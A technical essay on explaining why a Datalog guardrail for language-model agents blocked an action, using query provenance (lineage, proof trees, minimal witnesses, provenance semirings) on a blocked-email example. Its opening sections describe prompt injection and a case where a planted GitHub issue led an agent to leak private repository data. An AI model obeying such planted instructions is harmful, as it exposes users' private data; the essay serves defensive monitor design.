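# Explaining why an agent guardrail rule fired using query provenance

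## What happens when a guardrail rule fires, and what is there to explain?

A guardrail for a language-model agent is software that checks the agent's actions before they happen and blocks those that break a policy. Some guardrails write the policy as rules in Datalog, a logic-based language for querying databases, and store the history of the agent's run as database facts. In these guardrails, each block is the answer to a database query. Database theory has exact methods for tracing a query's answer back to the data behind it, and the resulting record is called the answer's provenance.

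A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools: functions that read files, search the web, send email or run code. A tool call is the model's request to use one of them. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the division of labour. The application tells the model which tools exist, the model emits a structured request with a tool name and arguments, the application's code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The loop continues until the model stops requesting tools. OpenAI documents the same flow for its own models. So there is a moment when the application holds the complete request and nothing has yet happened in the world, and a guardrail can step in there. (Tools that the provider runs on its own servers, such as Anthropic's web search, are usually finished before the application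 sees the call.)

Agents need checking partly because documents and web pages arrive in the same conversation as the user's instructions. An attacker can plant an instruction in a document, and the model may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection. The security company Invariant Labs showed that a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository could lead an agent to copy information from the user's private repositories into a public pull request. It coined the term "toxic agent flow" for this pattern. Reading an issue, reading a private repository and opening a pull request are all ordinary actions for a coding agent, and the harm comes from combining them in this sequence.

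Many deployed guardrails use a second language model to make the decision, but an injection can manipulate that model too. The older alternative from computer security is a reference monitor, a component outside the untrusted program that every sensitive action has to pass through. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that run shell commands. It runs each command in a disposable sandbox, infers from the system calls what the command did, and makes the effects permanent only if the policy permits them. In the paper's running example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. Because the two commands are identical, looking only at the blocked one won't reveal what was wrong.

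Tether records history as security labels on files, and a label alone does not identify the copy that raised it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a guardrail first posted under the name PCAS. FORGE suits explanation better because it keeps the individual events of the run. It turns these events into facts and decides each action by evaluating Datalog rules over those facts.

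### Datalog in brief

Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca (1989), in *What you always wanted to know about Datalog*, describe Datalog as a database query language built on logic programming. Its raw material is the fact, a statement such as `parent(alice, cho)`, meaning that Alice has Cho as a parent. Here `parent` is a predicate, and `alice` and `cho` are constants. A rule produces new facts from old ones:

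```
ancestor(x, y) :- parent(x, y).
ancestor(x, z) :- parent(x, y), ancestor(y, z).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The letters x, y and z are variables that stand for any constant. The part before `:-` is the rule's head and the part after it is the body. A rule fires when some choice of constants turns every part of the body into a known fact, and the head, with the same constants filled in, becomes a fact too. Facts that the rules receive as input are base facts, and facts that the rules conclude are derived facts. (The database literature speaks of the extensional and the intensional database, or EDB and IDB.)

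The second rule is recursive because `ancestor` appears in both its head and its body, so two short rules can follow a family line of any length. Agent policies need recursion too, because a message may depend on a tool result that depends on an earlier message, and nobody knows in advance how long the chain will be.

Krötzsch, in *Modern Datalog*, a set of lecture notes, gives the standard way to evaluate such a program. Let D be the set of base facts, and let T(X) be the set of all heads that the rules yield when their bodies match facts in X. Then

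X₀ = D, and Xᵢ₊₁ = T(Xᵢ) ∪ D.

Each round applies every rule in every possible way to the facts left by the previous round. In Krötzsch's family example, five base facts about mothers and fathers yield parents in round one, ancestors one generation back in round two, grandparents in round three, and a shared ancestor of two people in round four. Round five adds nothing, so the evaluation has reached a fixed point. The process always stops because ordinary Datalog rules never introduce new constants, and with n constants a predicate that takes k arguments can have at most nᵏ facts. The result is the unique smallest set that contains D and to which the rules can add nothing more, regardless of the order in which an engine applies them. Every derived fact in the set therefore has at least one proof tree, a chain of rule applications leading back to base facts.

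Policies often need negation as well, and Datalog treats a fact that is neither given nor derivable as false. Palumbo and colleagues use this in the rule `Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a)`, which blocks a protected call when the facts contain no approval for it. If negation and recursion are combined freely, the result can depend on the order in which rules are applied. In Krötzsch's example, one rule makes every human who is not an adult underage, and another makes every human who is not underage an adult. Given only that Alice is human, an engine that applies the rules one at a time will conclude that she is underage or an adult depending on which rule it tries first. The usual solution is stratified negation, which sorts predicates into layers and lets a rule negate only predicates that have been fully computed in lower layers. Even then, a new fact, such as an approval,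 can remove a conclusion, whereas in Datalog without negation new facts can only add conclusions.

### From a run to a verdict

FORGE records events, which are messages, tool calls and tool results. The recorded events of one run, together with their order or dependencies, form its trace. A thin wrapper around the code that calls the model or dispatches a tool reports each new event along with the earlier events that went into it. FORGE then draws an edge from each of those earlier events to the new one, building an event graph.

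An edge in this graph means only "may depend on". FORGE treats the model as a black box and cannot determine which earlier messages shaped a new one, so it links each new model message to every message in the history that the model received. Palumbo and colleagues accept that extra edges can cause needless blocks, because a missing edge would leave the policy without part of what happened. A user message has no cause inside the system, so FORGE by convention makes it depend on the last message the user could see.

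Several agents may run at once, so the graph does not put all events in a single sequence. An event that never reached an agent, directly or through others, has no path to that agent's actions. An action's context is its backward slice, which is all the events with a path to it.

Events with effects outside the system, or with security consequences, are actions. When an agent attempts one, FORGE holds the call and assembles the base facts. Some describe the action itself (which tool, with what arguments), some describe the identity and roles of whoever the agent is working for, and some come from the event graph. The monitor waits until its copy of the graph includes the action's whole backward slice. Then Soufflé, an existing Datalog engine, computes everything that follows from the facts and the policy, and FORGE reads off the verdict for action a:

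- If `Deny(a)` is among the results, FORGE blocks the action and returns a denial message.
- If `Deny(a)` is absent and `Allow(a)` is present, the action goes ahead.
- If neither is present, a default chosen for the deployment applies.

A denial thus overrides any number of permissions. The default supports both policies that permit everything except what a rule forbids and policies that forbid everything except what a rule permits. *Policy Walkthrough*, a demonstration page for SASY, the software project that hosts FORGE's code, shows another variant for an imaginary airline, with `IsAuthorized` and `Unauthorized` instead of `Allow` and `Deny`. In that policy, one rule authorizes every action, and others forbid particular cases, such as cancelling an uninsured reservation for a customer who is not a gold member.

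Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a forbidden action never executes, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the facts describe the run faithfully. The second condition also matters for explanations, because the rules treat a fact such as `UntrustedInput(e2)` as true. If someone has marked a harmless folder as untrusted, FORGE will derive the block correctly from a false premise, and an exact account of the derivation will include that premise.

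### A blocked email

This example is adapted from Palumbo and colleagues, with a second untrusted source added. A user asks an agent for a summary of a vendor. The agent reads a document from the vendor, a web page and an internal secret file, then tries to email an outside address.

| Event | Content | Base facts |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | User's request | none |
| e2 | Untrusted vendor document | `UntrustedInput(e2)` |
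| e3 | Untrusted web page | `UntrustedInput(e3)` |
| e4 | Secret file | `SensitiveInput(e4)` |
| e5 | Email to an outside address | `ExternalSend(e5)`, `DependsOn(e5, e2)`, `DependsOn(e5, e3)`, `DependsOn(e5, e4)` |

That makes seven base facts. `DependsOn(e5, e2)` means that e5 may depend on e2, so the corresponding edge in the graph runs from e2 to e5. A real FORGE graph would also include the tool calls that fetched the three sources, with edges among them, and a link between e5 and the user's request, e1. The example omits that link because e1 is neither untrusted nor sensitive, so the link could not contribute to a denial. It omits the tool calls and their edges because they would only add longer paths to the same verdict.

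The policy consists of FORGE's five toxic-flow rules, here with labels for reference:

```
R1   Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
R2   Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
R3   HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
R4   HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
R5   Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

R1 and R2 mark an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or may depend on a tainted event. R3 and R4 do the same for secrets. R5 denies an external send that carries both marks. The evaluation starts from the seven base facts and runs as follows.

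| Round | New facts | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Tainted(e2)`, `Tainted(e3)` | R1, from the two `UntrustedInput` facts |
| 1 | `HasSecret(e4)` | R3, from `SensitiveInput(e4)` |
| 2 | `Tainted(e5)` | R2, once through e2 and once through e3 |
| 2 | `HasSecret(e5)` | R4, through e4 |
| 3 | `Deny(e5)` | R5, from `ExternalSend(e5)`, `Tainted(e5)` and `HasSecret(e5)` |
| 4 | none | fixed point |

The final set has thirteen facts, including `Deny(e5)`, so FORGE blocks the email. The denial requires both marks. Under this policy, the agent may email strangers a summary of untrusted web pages. It may also email them the secret file if nothing untrusted has entered its context, though a cautious administrator might want to add a rule forbidding that.

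Round 2 derives `Tainted(e5)` in two ways. The engine needs to derive the fact only once, and either untrusted source alone would lead to the same verdict. But an explanation has to name the vendor document, the web page, or both.

### Four questions about one block

"Why did the guardrail block the email?" can be a request for several different things.

Someone may want to know which rule fired. Here it was R5, the only rule that can produce a denial, so the answer is the same for every toxic-flow block in every run, whichever document or secret was involved. Naming the rule is more informative in a larger policy, such as Palumbo and colleagues' airline policy with its several dozen rules, but the answer is still general.

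Or the question may be which facts satisfied the rule. R5 matched `ExternalSend(e5)`, `Tainted(e5)` and `HasSecret(e5)`. Two of these are derived from other facts, so a useful answer traces them back to base facts, where there is a choice between e2 and e3. Query provenance answers this question by recording how a query result follows from base facts.

A person reading a log will more often ask which events those facts came from. Answering that takes query provenance and a mapping from facts to events, and the mapping involves some decisions. `UntrustedInput(e2)` belongs to e2, but `DependsOn(e5, e2)` concerns two events, one of which is the blocked action. Some facts belong to no event. For example, a rule in another of Palumbo and colleagues' policies, for agents that query a drug database, requires the fact `HasRole("fda-access")`, which FORGE obtains by checking the user's credentials.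 An explanation that lists only messages and tool calls would have to omit that fact.

The last question is why the model attempted the email, which the derivation of `Deny(e5)` doesn't explain. The vendor document may have contained a planted instruction, the user's request may have named the outside address, or the model may have confused two recipients. In all three cases, the policy would receive the same seven base facts and deny the email. Palumbo and colleagues designed FORGE this way deliberately; for enforcement, they write, "we need not model *why* it made that choice." A monitor that had to work out the model's reasons before it could block anything would be far less dependable. The drawback is that FORGE's records don't include those reasons.

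These questions are easy to confuse because two research traditions use the word "provenance" differently. Palumbo and colleagues use it for the messages, tool results and approvals that may have influenced an action. In database theory, it concerns the answer to a query. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (2023) studies explanations that consist of subsets of the database from which a given answer follows. It is clearer to call the relation between events "event dependency" and the record of a derivation "query provenance". In FORGE, event dependencies enter the policy as `DependsOn` facts, and query provenance then shows which of those facts a denial used. After a hundred messages, the email's backward slice may contain all hundred, but five base facts are enough to derive the denial: the email is an external send, it may depend on a certain document, that document is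 untrusted, the email may also depend on a certain file, and that file is secret.

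## Which facts made the rule true?

Seven base facts went into the decision to block the email, and the denial would survive the loss of some of them. Short labels make it easier to write down sets of these facts:

| Label | Base fact | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x | `ExternalSend(e5)` | the email goes to an outside address |
| u2 | `UntrustedInput(e2)` | the vendor document is untrusted |
| u3 | `UntrustedInput(e3)` | the web page is untrusted |
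| s4 | `SensitiveInput(e4)` | the file is secret |
| d2 | `DependsOn(e5, e2)` | the email may depend on the vendor document |
| d3 | `DependsOn(e5, e3)` | the email may depend on the web page |
| d4 | `DependsOn(e5, e4)` | the email may depend on the secret file |

### Lineage

One early definition puts every fact that contributed to an answer into a single set, called the answer's lineage. *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, by Cui and Widom, applies this definition, which they developed with Janet Wiener. A data warehouse gathers data from several sources and computes summaries from it, and an analyst who doubts a line in a summary wants to see the source rows that produced it.

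Suppose an operation Op on tables T₁, …, Tₘ produces the row t. The lineage of t consists of the largest subsets T₁\*, …, Tₘ\* of those tables that meet two conditions:

- Op(T₁\*, …, Tₘ\*) = {t}, so the chosen rows produce t and nothing else.
- For every row r in any Tᵢ\*, Op still returns something when r alone stands in for Tᵢ\*, so no chosen row is idle.

When a query has several operations, its lineage is found by tracing back through them one at a time. In Cui and Widom's example, a query joins two tables, keeps the values above zero, and adds them up. The result row (2, 8) has the lineage (2, b) in one table and (b, 3) and (b, 5) in the other. The row (b, 0) is not in the lineage because the filter removed it. A single set is the right answer here because the total of 8 depends on both the 3 and the 5.

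For the email, lineage returns all seven facts. (Cui and Widom's definition does not cover recursion, but the chains in this example are short enough to write out without it.) This is a correct list of everything that contributed, but it suggests that the denial needed both the vendor document and the web page, when either would have been enough. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009) make the same criticism in *Provenance in Databases*, using a travel database. The agency BayTours appears in a list of firms offering boat tours. Its lineage contains the agency's own row and two boat tours, one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey, but does not show that one tour would be enough.

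### Witnesses

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) keeps alternative derivations separate. Its basic unit is the witness, a set of base facts sufficient to derive the result. BayTours has one witness for each tour.

A witness for the denied email must contain x, s4 and d4, plus at least one of two pairs, u2 with d2 or u3 with d3. Seven sets qualify, including the set of all seven facts. Adding an irrelevant fact to a witness gives another witness, so twenty facts about unrelated events would bring the total above seven million.

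Buneman, Khanna and Tan therefore kept only the witnesses that correspond to a proof of the answer. This smaller collection is the why-provenance. For the email it has two members:

W₂ = {x, u2, d2, s4, d4}

W₃ = {x, u3, d3, s4, d4}

The first explains the block through the vendor document and the second through the web page.

### Proof trees

For Datalog, "corresponds to a proof" has an exact meaning. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* defines a proof tree as a finite tree with a fact at each node. The root holds the fact to explain, and every leaf holds a base fact. Wherever a node has children, some rule, with constants in place of its variables, has the node's fact as its head and the children's facts as its body. `Deny(e5)` has exactly two proof trees:

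```
Through the vendor document

Deny(e5)                         by R5
├─ ExternalSend(e5)
├─ Tainted(e5)                   by R2
│  ├─ DependsOn(e5, e2)
│  └─ Tainted(e2)                by R1
│     └─ UntrustedInput(e2)
└─ HasSecret(e5)                 by R4
   ├─ DependsOn(e5, e4)
   └─ HasSecret(e4)              by R3
      └─ SensitiveInput(e4)

Through the web page

Deny(e5)                         by R5
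├─ ExternalSend(e5)
├─ Tainted(e5)                   by R2
│  ├─ DependsOn(e5, e3)
│  └─ Tainted(e3)                by R1
│     └─ UntrustedInput(e3)
└─ HasSecret(e5)                 by R4
   ├─ DependsOn(e5, e4)
   └─ HasSecret(e4)              by R3
      └─ SensitiveInput(e4)
```

The set of facts at a tree's leaves is its support, and the why-provenance of a fact α collects the supports of all its proof trees:

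why(α) = { support(T) : T is a proof tree of α }

The supports of the two trees are W₂ and W₃. Palumbo and colleagues' original version of the example has one untrusted document, five base facts, and only one tree, whose leaves use all five facts.

Proof trees also show why two sets can represent all seven witnesses. If a set of base facts is enough for the denial, some proof tree has all its leaves in that set, so the set contains the tree's support.

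Why-provenance depends on how the rules are written, however. Suppose an administrator replaces R1 with this:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e), UntrustedInput(f).
```

The extra condition doesn't change which actions the policy blocks, because f can be the same event as e. But f can also be a different event, so a proof that goes through the vendor document may now also use the web page's untrusted status, and the why-provenance of `Deny(e5)` grows to four members. The new ones are W₂ with u3 added and W₃ with u2 added. Cheney and colleagues show the same effect with a one-line query and a redundant variant of it. The University of Washington's *Data Provenance* (2013), a set of lecture slides, has an example where lineage returns {Y, Z} and why-provenance returns {Y} and {Y, Z}, although Y alone suffices.

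A witness is minimal if removing any one of its facts means the result no longer follows. W₂ and W₃ are minimal, but the two padded sets are not. Rewriting a policy in an equivalent form doesn't change its minimal witnesses, because whether a set of facts is sufficient depends only on what can be derived from it using the rules.

### Proofs that take a detour

Recursion can bring in superfluous facts even when nobody has written a clumsy rule. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* illustrates this with a program about accessibility:

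```
A(x) :- S(x).
A(x) :- A(y), A(z), T(y, z, x).
```

Here `S(x)` means that x is a starting point, `A(x)` means that x is accessible, and `T(y, z, x)` means that x becomes accessible once both y and z are. The base facts are `S(a)`, `T(a, a, b)`, `T(a, a, c)`, `T(a, a, d)` and `T(b, c, a)`.

There is a quick proof of `A(d)`. Since a is a starting point, it is accessible, and `T(a, a, d)` then makes d accessible. The support is {`S(a)`, `T(a, a, d)`}. But the second rule needs `A(a)` twice, once for y and once for z, and a proof tree may derive the two copies differently:

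```
A(d)
├─ A(a) ── S(a)
├─ A(a)
│  ├─ A(b)
│  │  ├─ A(a) ── S(a)
│  │  ├─ A(a) ── S(a)
│  │  └─ T(a, a, b)
│  ├─ A(c)
│  │  ├─ A(a) ── S(a)
│  │  ├─ A(a) ── S(a)
│  │  └─ T(a, a, c)
│  └─ T(b, c, a)
└─ T(a, a, d)
```

This tree goes from a to b and c, then back to a. Every step follows a rule, and the leaves include all five base facts. So the why-provenance of `A(d)` has two members, the two-fact set and the whole database. Three of the five facts only show again that a is accessible, which had to be established already to reach b and c.

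One can insert the same detour at any `A(a)` in the larger tree, and then again in the result, so `A(d)` has infinitely many proof trees. There are still only two supports. A support is a subset of the base facts, five facts have only 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and using a fact for the hundredth time does not change the set. (Provenance polynomials count the uses, so they lose this protection.)

FORGE's taint and secrecy rules can't produce this kind of circular derivation, because they follow `DependsOn` facts from an event to earlier events, and no event comes before itself. Palumbo and colleagues also propose Datalog for delegation and for management authorization through a reporting chain. Those policies might produce circular derivations, because organizational data can contain loops. For example, if two teams may each act on the other's behalf, a rule that follows delegations can derive a team's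 authority from that same authority.

### Ruling out the odd proofs

*Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues, 2022) examines two restrictions that would exclude the detour. In a non-recursive proof tree, no fact appears below itself. A minimal-depth proof tree has the smallest depth of any proof tree for the same fact, where depth is the number of steps on the longest path from root to leaf. The detour has a fact below itself and has depth 4, while the quick proof of `A(d)` has depth 2, so either restriction leaves only the two-fact explanation.

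Minimal depth matters in practice because FORGE uses the Soufflé engine, which, as Bourgaux and colleagues note, stores only minimal-depth trees. This restriction can discard good explanations along with bad ones. Suppose the agent first summarized the web page in a message, and the email depended on the page only through that message. The proof through the web page would have depth 4, against 3 for the vendor document, so the web page would drop out of the explanation. If there were also an extra message between the email and the secret file, every proof would have a depth of at least 4, and the web page would return to the explanation, although nothing about it had changed. I doubt that such a restriction would be useful to someone investigating an incident.

 

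Neither restriction catches every odd proof. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* keeps the two accessibility rules and changes the base facts to `S(a)`, `S(b)`, `T(a, a, c)`, `T(b, b, c)` and `T(c, c, d)`. There are now two starting points, and c is accessible from either. One proof of `A(d)` uses both:

```
A(d)
├─ A(c)
│  ├─ A(a) ── S(a)
│  ├─ A(a) ── S(a)
│  └─ T(a, a, c)
├─ A(c)
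│  ├─ A(b) ── S(b)
│  ├─ A(b) ── S(b)
│  └─ T(b, b, c)
└─ T(c, c, d)
```

No fact lies below itself, and every proof of `A(d)` has depth 3, so the tree passes both tests. Its support is again the whole database, because it derives `A(c)` from a in one place and from b in another. The paper fixes this with unambiguous proof trees, in which all occurrences of a fact have identical subtrees. That leaves two explanations of three facts each. One derives `A(c)` from a, the other derives it from b, and both finish with `T(c, c, d)`. The email would need the same fix if its policy tested `Tainted(e5)` in two places, since a proof could then derive it from the vendor document in one place and from the web page in the other.

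Unambiguous trees also rule out the earlier detour. If `A(a)` appeared below another `A(a)`, the two subtrees would have to be identical, and a finite tree cannot be identical to a smaller part of itself.

Restricting proof trees to unambiguous ones never excludes a minimal witness. The paper proves that every derivable fact has an unambiguous proof tree. So if the rules run on a minimal witness W alone, the result has an unambiguous tree whose leaves are all in W. Those leaves must make up all of W, because otherwise a smaller set would have been enough to derive the result.

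An unambiguous proof tree can still contain unnecessary facts, even with FORGE's toxic-flow rules. Suppose a single document is both untrusted and secret, and the email depends on it both directly and through a summary. A proof can trace the taint along the direct link and the secret through the summary. The tree is unambiguous because no derived fact occurs twice, but the two facts about the summary are unnecessary because the direct link is enough to trace both.

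In *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026) regard enumerating explanations from unambiguous trees as the state of the art, but they doubt that a user wants a very long list of nearly identical explanations. They propose returning a few explanations that differ as much as possible. The distance between two explanations is the number of facts that appear in only one of them, so the distance between W₂ and W₃ is four.

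### Finding one minimal witness

If one explanation is enough, a guardrail can find a minimal witness without building any proof trees. It only has to ask the Datalog engine, repeatedly, whether a given set of facts still yields the denial. For rules without negation, the procedure is:

1. Start with W as the set of all base facts.
2. Pick a fact in W that has not had its turn, drop it, and evaluate the rules again.
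3. If the denial has disappeared, restore the fact. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Stop when every fact has had one turn.

On the email, with the facts in the order u2, u3, d2, d3, x, s4, d4, it runs like this:

| Fact dropped | Is `Deny(e5)` still derivable? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| u2 | yes, through the web page | leave out |
| u3 | no, neither source is untrusted any more | restore |
| d2 | yes | leave out |
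| d3 | no | restore |
| x | no | restore |
| s4 | no | restore |
| d4 | no | restore |

The result is W₃, the explanation through the web page.

The procedure works because, without negation, adding facts never removes a conclusion. A proof tree over a set of facts is still a proof tree when more facts are added. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (Rodler, 2020) defines the general condition, which is called monotonicity. A property p of sets is monotone if p(∅) = 0 and X ⊆ Y implies p(X) ≤ p(Y), where p(X) is 1 if the property holds for X and 0 otherwise. Here p(X) = 1 means that the rules derive `Deny(e5)` from X.

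The final W is a witness because the procedure removes a fact only if the remaining facts still yield the denial. W is also minimal. For any fact f in W, when the procedure tested f, the other facts remaining at that point did not yield the denial. The set could only shrink after that, so W without f is a subset of those facts and, by monotonicity, does not yield the denial either. The same is true if several facts are removed from W, since that leaves an even smaller set. One pass is therefore enough. The argument fails for rules with negation, because removing an approval can create a denial.

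QuickXPlain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, does the same job but tests facts in groups. It splits the candidates into two halves and tests whether the first half suffices. If so, it discards the second half after that single test. If not, it holds the first half fixed while searching the second for the facts still needed, then holds those facts fixed while searching the first half. It also accepts a background set of facts, which it assumes and leaves out of the answer. A guardrail could put x in this set, since anyone reading about a blocked external email already knows the email was external.

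Different orders can give different minimal witnesses. If u3 had come first in the table, the procedure would have left out the web page and returned W₂. The outcome depends on which of u2, d2, u3 and d3 the procedure tests first, because dropping that fact breaks one route and makes every fact on the other route necessary. Some order produces each minimal witness, because if the procedure tests all the facts outside that witness first, it drops every one of them.

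An order that looks neutral can therefore slant the explanation. If a guardrail tests facts in the order the events occurred, it will drop the vendor document and name the web page, even if the planted instruction was in the vendor document. The procedure also doesn't favor short chains. If the email depended on the vendor document both directly and through a summary, and the direct link was tested first, the procedure could return the six-fact chain through the summary. That set is minimal because none of its facts can be removed, even though a five-fact witness exists.

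## How can a record show the way the facts combined?

W₂ and W₃ list the facts behind each explanation of the blocked email, but a set can't show that a proof used one fact twice, or that two different proofs used the same facts. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) proposed a record that keeps both kinds of information. Green and his colleagues had noticed that database researchers kept arriving at the same calculation. Some attached true-or-false conditions to rows, to handle incomplete data. Others attached random events, numbers of duplicate copies, or sets of contributing source rows. In every case, a query combined these labels one way when it joined rows and another way when it merged alternatives.

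Their proposal leaves the labels abstract. Every base fact gets a variable. Where a rule uses several facts together, their labels are multiplied, and where a fact has several derivations, the results are added. For the email, the short labels x, u2, u3, s4, d2, d3 and d4 can serve as the variables:

```
Tainted(e2)   = u2
Tainted(e3)   = u3
Tainted(e5)   = d2·u2 + d3·u3
HasSecret(e4) = s4
HasSecret(e5) = d4·s4
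Deny(e5)      = x·(d2·u2 + d3·u3)·(d4·s4)
              = x·d2·u2·d4·s4 + x·d3·u3·d4·s4
```

The last line is the how-provenance of the denial. Each product in it, or monomial, corresponds to one of the two proof trees and multiplies the facts at that tree's leaves. The same holds for any Datalog program:

how(α) = the sum, over all proof trees T of α, of the product of the labels at T's leaves

For this email the polynomial contains exactly what the why-provenance contains, because neither proof repeats a fact and the two proofs have different leaves.

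### Squares and coefficients

Suppose the agent instead reads an incoming email, e6, from a customer. The email is untrusted because an outsider wrote it, and secret because it contains the customer's bank details. The agent then tries to send a summary, e7, to an outside address. There are four base facts: x7 for `ExternalSend(e7)`, d6 for `DependsOn(e7, e6)`, u6 for `UntrustedInput(e6)` and s6 for `SensitiveInput(e6)`. The taint reaches e7 as d6·u6 and the secret as d6·s6, so

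Deny(e7) = x7·(d6·u6)·(d6·s6) = x7·d6²·u6·s6.

The square shows that the proof used the same dependency twice, once for the taint and once for the secret. If a single variable m represented the incoming email in place of both u6 and s6, the record would be x7·d6²·m². A reader could then see that one email contributed to the block in two ways. Why-provenance would contain only the set {x7, d6, m}.

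Coefficients count proofs that have the same leaves. If the policy also contained a copy of R5 with its conditions reordered, every proof of a denial would have two versions, and each monomial would have the coefficient 2.

Green and colleagues give an example in which the extra detail changes a decision. Their query returns five answers from a table with three rows. One answer has the polynomial 2r² + rs, and another has 2s² + rs, where r and s are rows of the table. Both have the lineage {r, s} (which the 2007 paper calls "why-provenance"), so lineage can't show which answer would survive if row r turned out to be wrong. Setting r to 0 in the polynomials turns the first into 0, so that answer is lost, and the second into 2s², so that answer still has two derivations.

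Between lineage and the full polynomial there are several intermediate records. Tannen (2017), in *The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance*, reduces one polynomial step by step to show what each of them loses. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with the email's x, the example runs as follows:

| Record | What it drops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full polynomial | nothing | 2a²b + ab + 5b² + ac |
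| Boolean-coefficient polynomial | coefficients | a²b + ab + b² + ac |
| Trio | exponents | 3ab + 5b + ac |
| Why-provenance | coefficients and exponents | ab + b + ac |
| Absorptive polynomial | coefficients, and any monomial that is a multiple of another | ab + b² + ac |
| Minimal witnesses | coefficients, exponents, and any set that contains another | b + ac |
| Lineage | the separation between alternatives | abc |

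The full polynomial records nine proofs. Why-provenance reduces them to the three sets {a, b}, {b} and {a, c}. The set {a, b} is not minimal, because b alone is enough.

Why-provenance combines sets of facts only by collecting them and forming unions, and neither operation removes a set that contains a smaller one. The recorded sets are therefore not always minimal, though descriptions of why-provenance often say they are. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), which uses provenance to study what a set of capabilities lets a program do, describes the why-provenance semiring as recording minimal sets of facts. *Semiring Evaluation*, a manual page for the database extension ProvSQL, also calls them minimal witnesses. A guardrail that is supposed to give users a minimal explanation needs an extra step to remove the larger sets.

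### Why the labels obey these laws

The calculation above relied on ordinary school algebra when it multiplied out the brackets. Green and colleagues asked which algebraic laws the labels have to obey, and found the answer in how databases work. A database engine rewrites a query before running it, usually for speed. It may join three tables in any order, or merge two lists before joining them to a third. Since the rewritten query returns the same rows, it ought to return them with the same labels. Each permitted rewriting then corresponds to a law:

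| Rewriting | Law |
|---|---|
| Merge alternatives in any order or grouping | a + b = b + a, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c) |
| Join tables in any order or grouping | a·b = b·a, (a·b)·c = a·(b·c) |
| Join a table to a merged list, or join it to each part and then merge | a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c |
| Merge with an empty table | a + 0 = a |
| Apply a condition that is always true | a·1 = a |
| Apply a condition that is always false | a·0 = 0 |

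A set of labels is a commutative semiring if it has two operations and two special elements, 0 and 1, that obey these laws. It resembles arithmetic without subtraction or division. Green and colleagues show that the standard rewritings preserve labels if and only if the labels form a commutative semiring. An absent fact has the label 0, and a fact that nobody wants to track can have the label 1.

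*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a proposal for controlling how AI agents use data, gives an example of the distributive law. A query that joins first and then aggregates yields a₁·b₁ + a₁·b₂, and one that aggregates first yields a₁·(b₁ + b₂). The two expressions are written differently but are the same polynomial.

Two familiar identities are missing from the table: a + a = a and a·a = a. They hold for sets, where merging a list with itself changes nothing. They fail when the engine counts duplicates, because merging a list with itself doubles every count. So the laws guarantee that reordering a rule leaves the polynomial alone, but adding a redundant condition can change it. With the padded taint rule, `Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e), UntrustedInput(f)`, the vendor document's label becomes u2·(u2 + u3) and the denial has four monomials:

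Deny(e5) = x·d4·s4·(d2·u2² + d2·u2·u3 + d3·u3² + d3·u2·u3)

*Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026), which studies SQL queries that filter on totals, treats the same difficulty as unavoidable: outside Boolean provenance, the way someone writes a query affects its provenance. The polynomial therefore depends on how the policy is written. Two administrators who enforce the same restrictions with different rules may get different polynomials for the same block, even though the minimal witnesses are the same.

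### Compute once, evaluate many times

A reviewer can replace the variables with values from any commutative semiring and work out the result, which will be the same as if the query had carried those values from the start.

This follows from a theorem about homomorphisms, which are functions that respect the two operations. A function h from one semiring to another is a homomorphism if h(0) = 0, h(1) = 1, h(a + b) = h(a) + h(b) and h(a·b) = h(a)·h(b). Green and colleagues prove that, for queries without negation or recursion,

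q(h(R)) = h(q(R))

for every query q and labelled table R, exactly when h is a homomorphism. Changing the input labels and then running the query gives the same result as running the query and then changing the output labels. They also show that any choice of values for the variables extends to one and only one homomorphism from polynomials, which is simply to substitute the values and calculate. In their example, with five copies of row r and one of row s, the polynomial 2r² + rs gives 2·25 + 5 = 55. Counting the duplicates directly also gives 55.

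For the email, suppose a reviewer needs one minute to check each fact, except that u2 takes five minutes and u3 takes two. Suppose also that the reviewer is 90% confident in u2, 60% in u3, 80% in s4 and certain of the rest. The same polynomial then answers six different questions:

| Semiring | + | · | 0 and 1 | Answer for `Deny(e5)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean: does the denial follow? | or | and | false, true | true |
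| Counting: how many proofs are there? | addition | multiplication | 0, 1 | 2 |
| Why-provenance: which facts does each proof use? | union | union of each pair of sets | ∅, {∅} | {W₂, W₃} |
| Minimal witnesses: which sets are just sufficient? | union, then drop any set containing another | union of each pair, then the same | ∅, {∅} | {W₂, W₃} |
| Minimum cost: what is the cheapest proof to check? | minimum | addition | ∞, 0 | 6 minutes, through the web page |
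| Best probability: how likely is the likeliest proof? | maximum | multiplication | 0, 1 | 0.72, through the vendor document |

The last two rows give different sources. The web page is quicker to check, but the proof through the vendor document is more likely to be sound (0.72 against 0.48). A guardrail that shows only one explanation has to be designed to favor either quick checking or likely soundness.

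Substituting 0 for a variable answers a what-if question without running the rules again. If an administrator trusts the vendor, u2 becomes 0 and the first monomial disappears, but the second still produces the denial. If the web page becomes trusted as well, the whole polynomial is 0 and the denial disappears. This works only for rules without negation, because negation needs an operation that semirings don't have.

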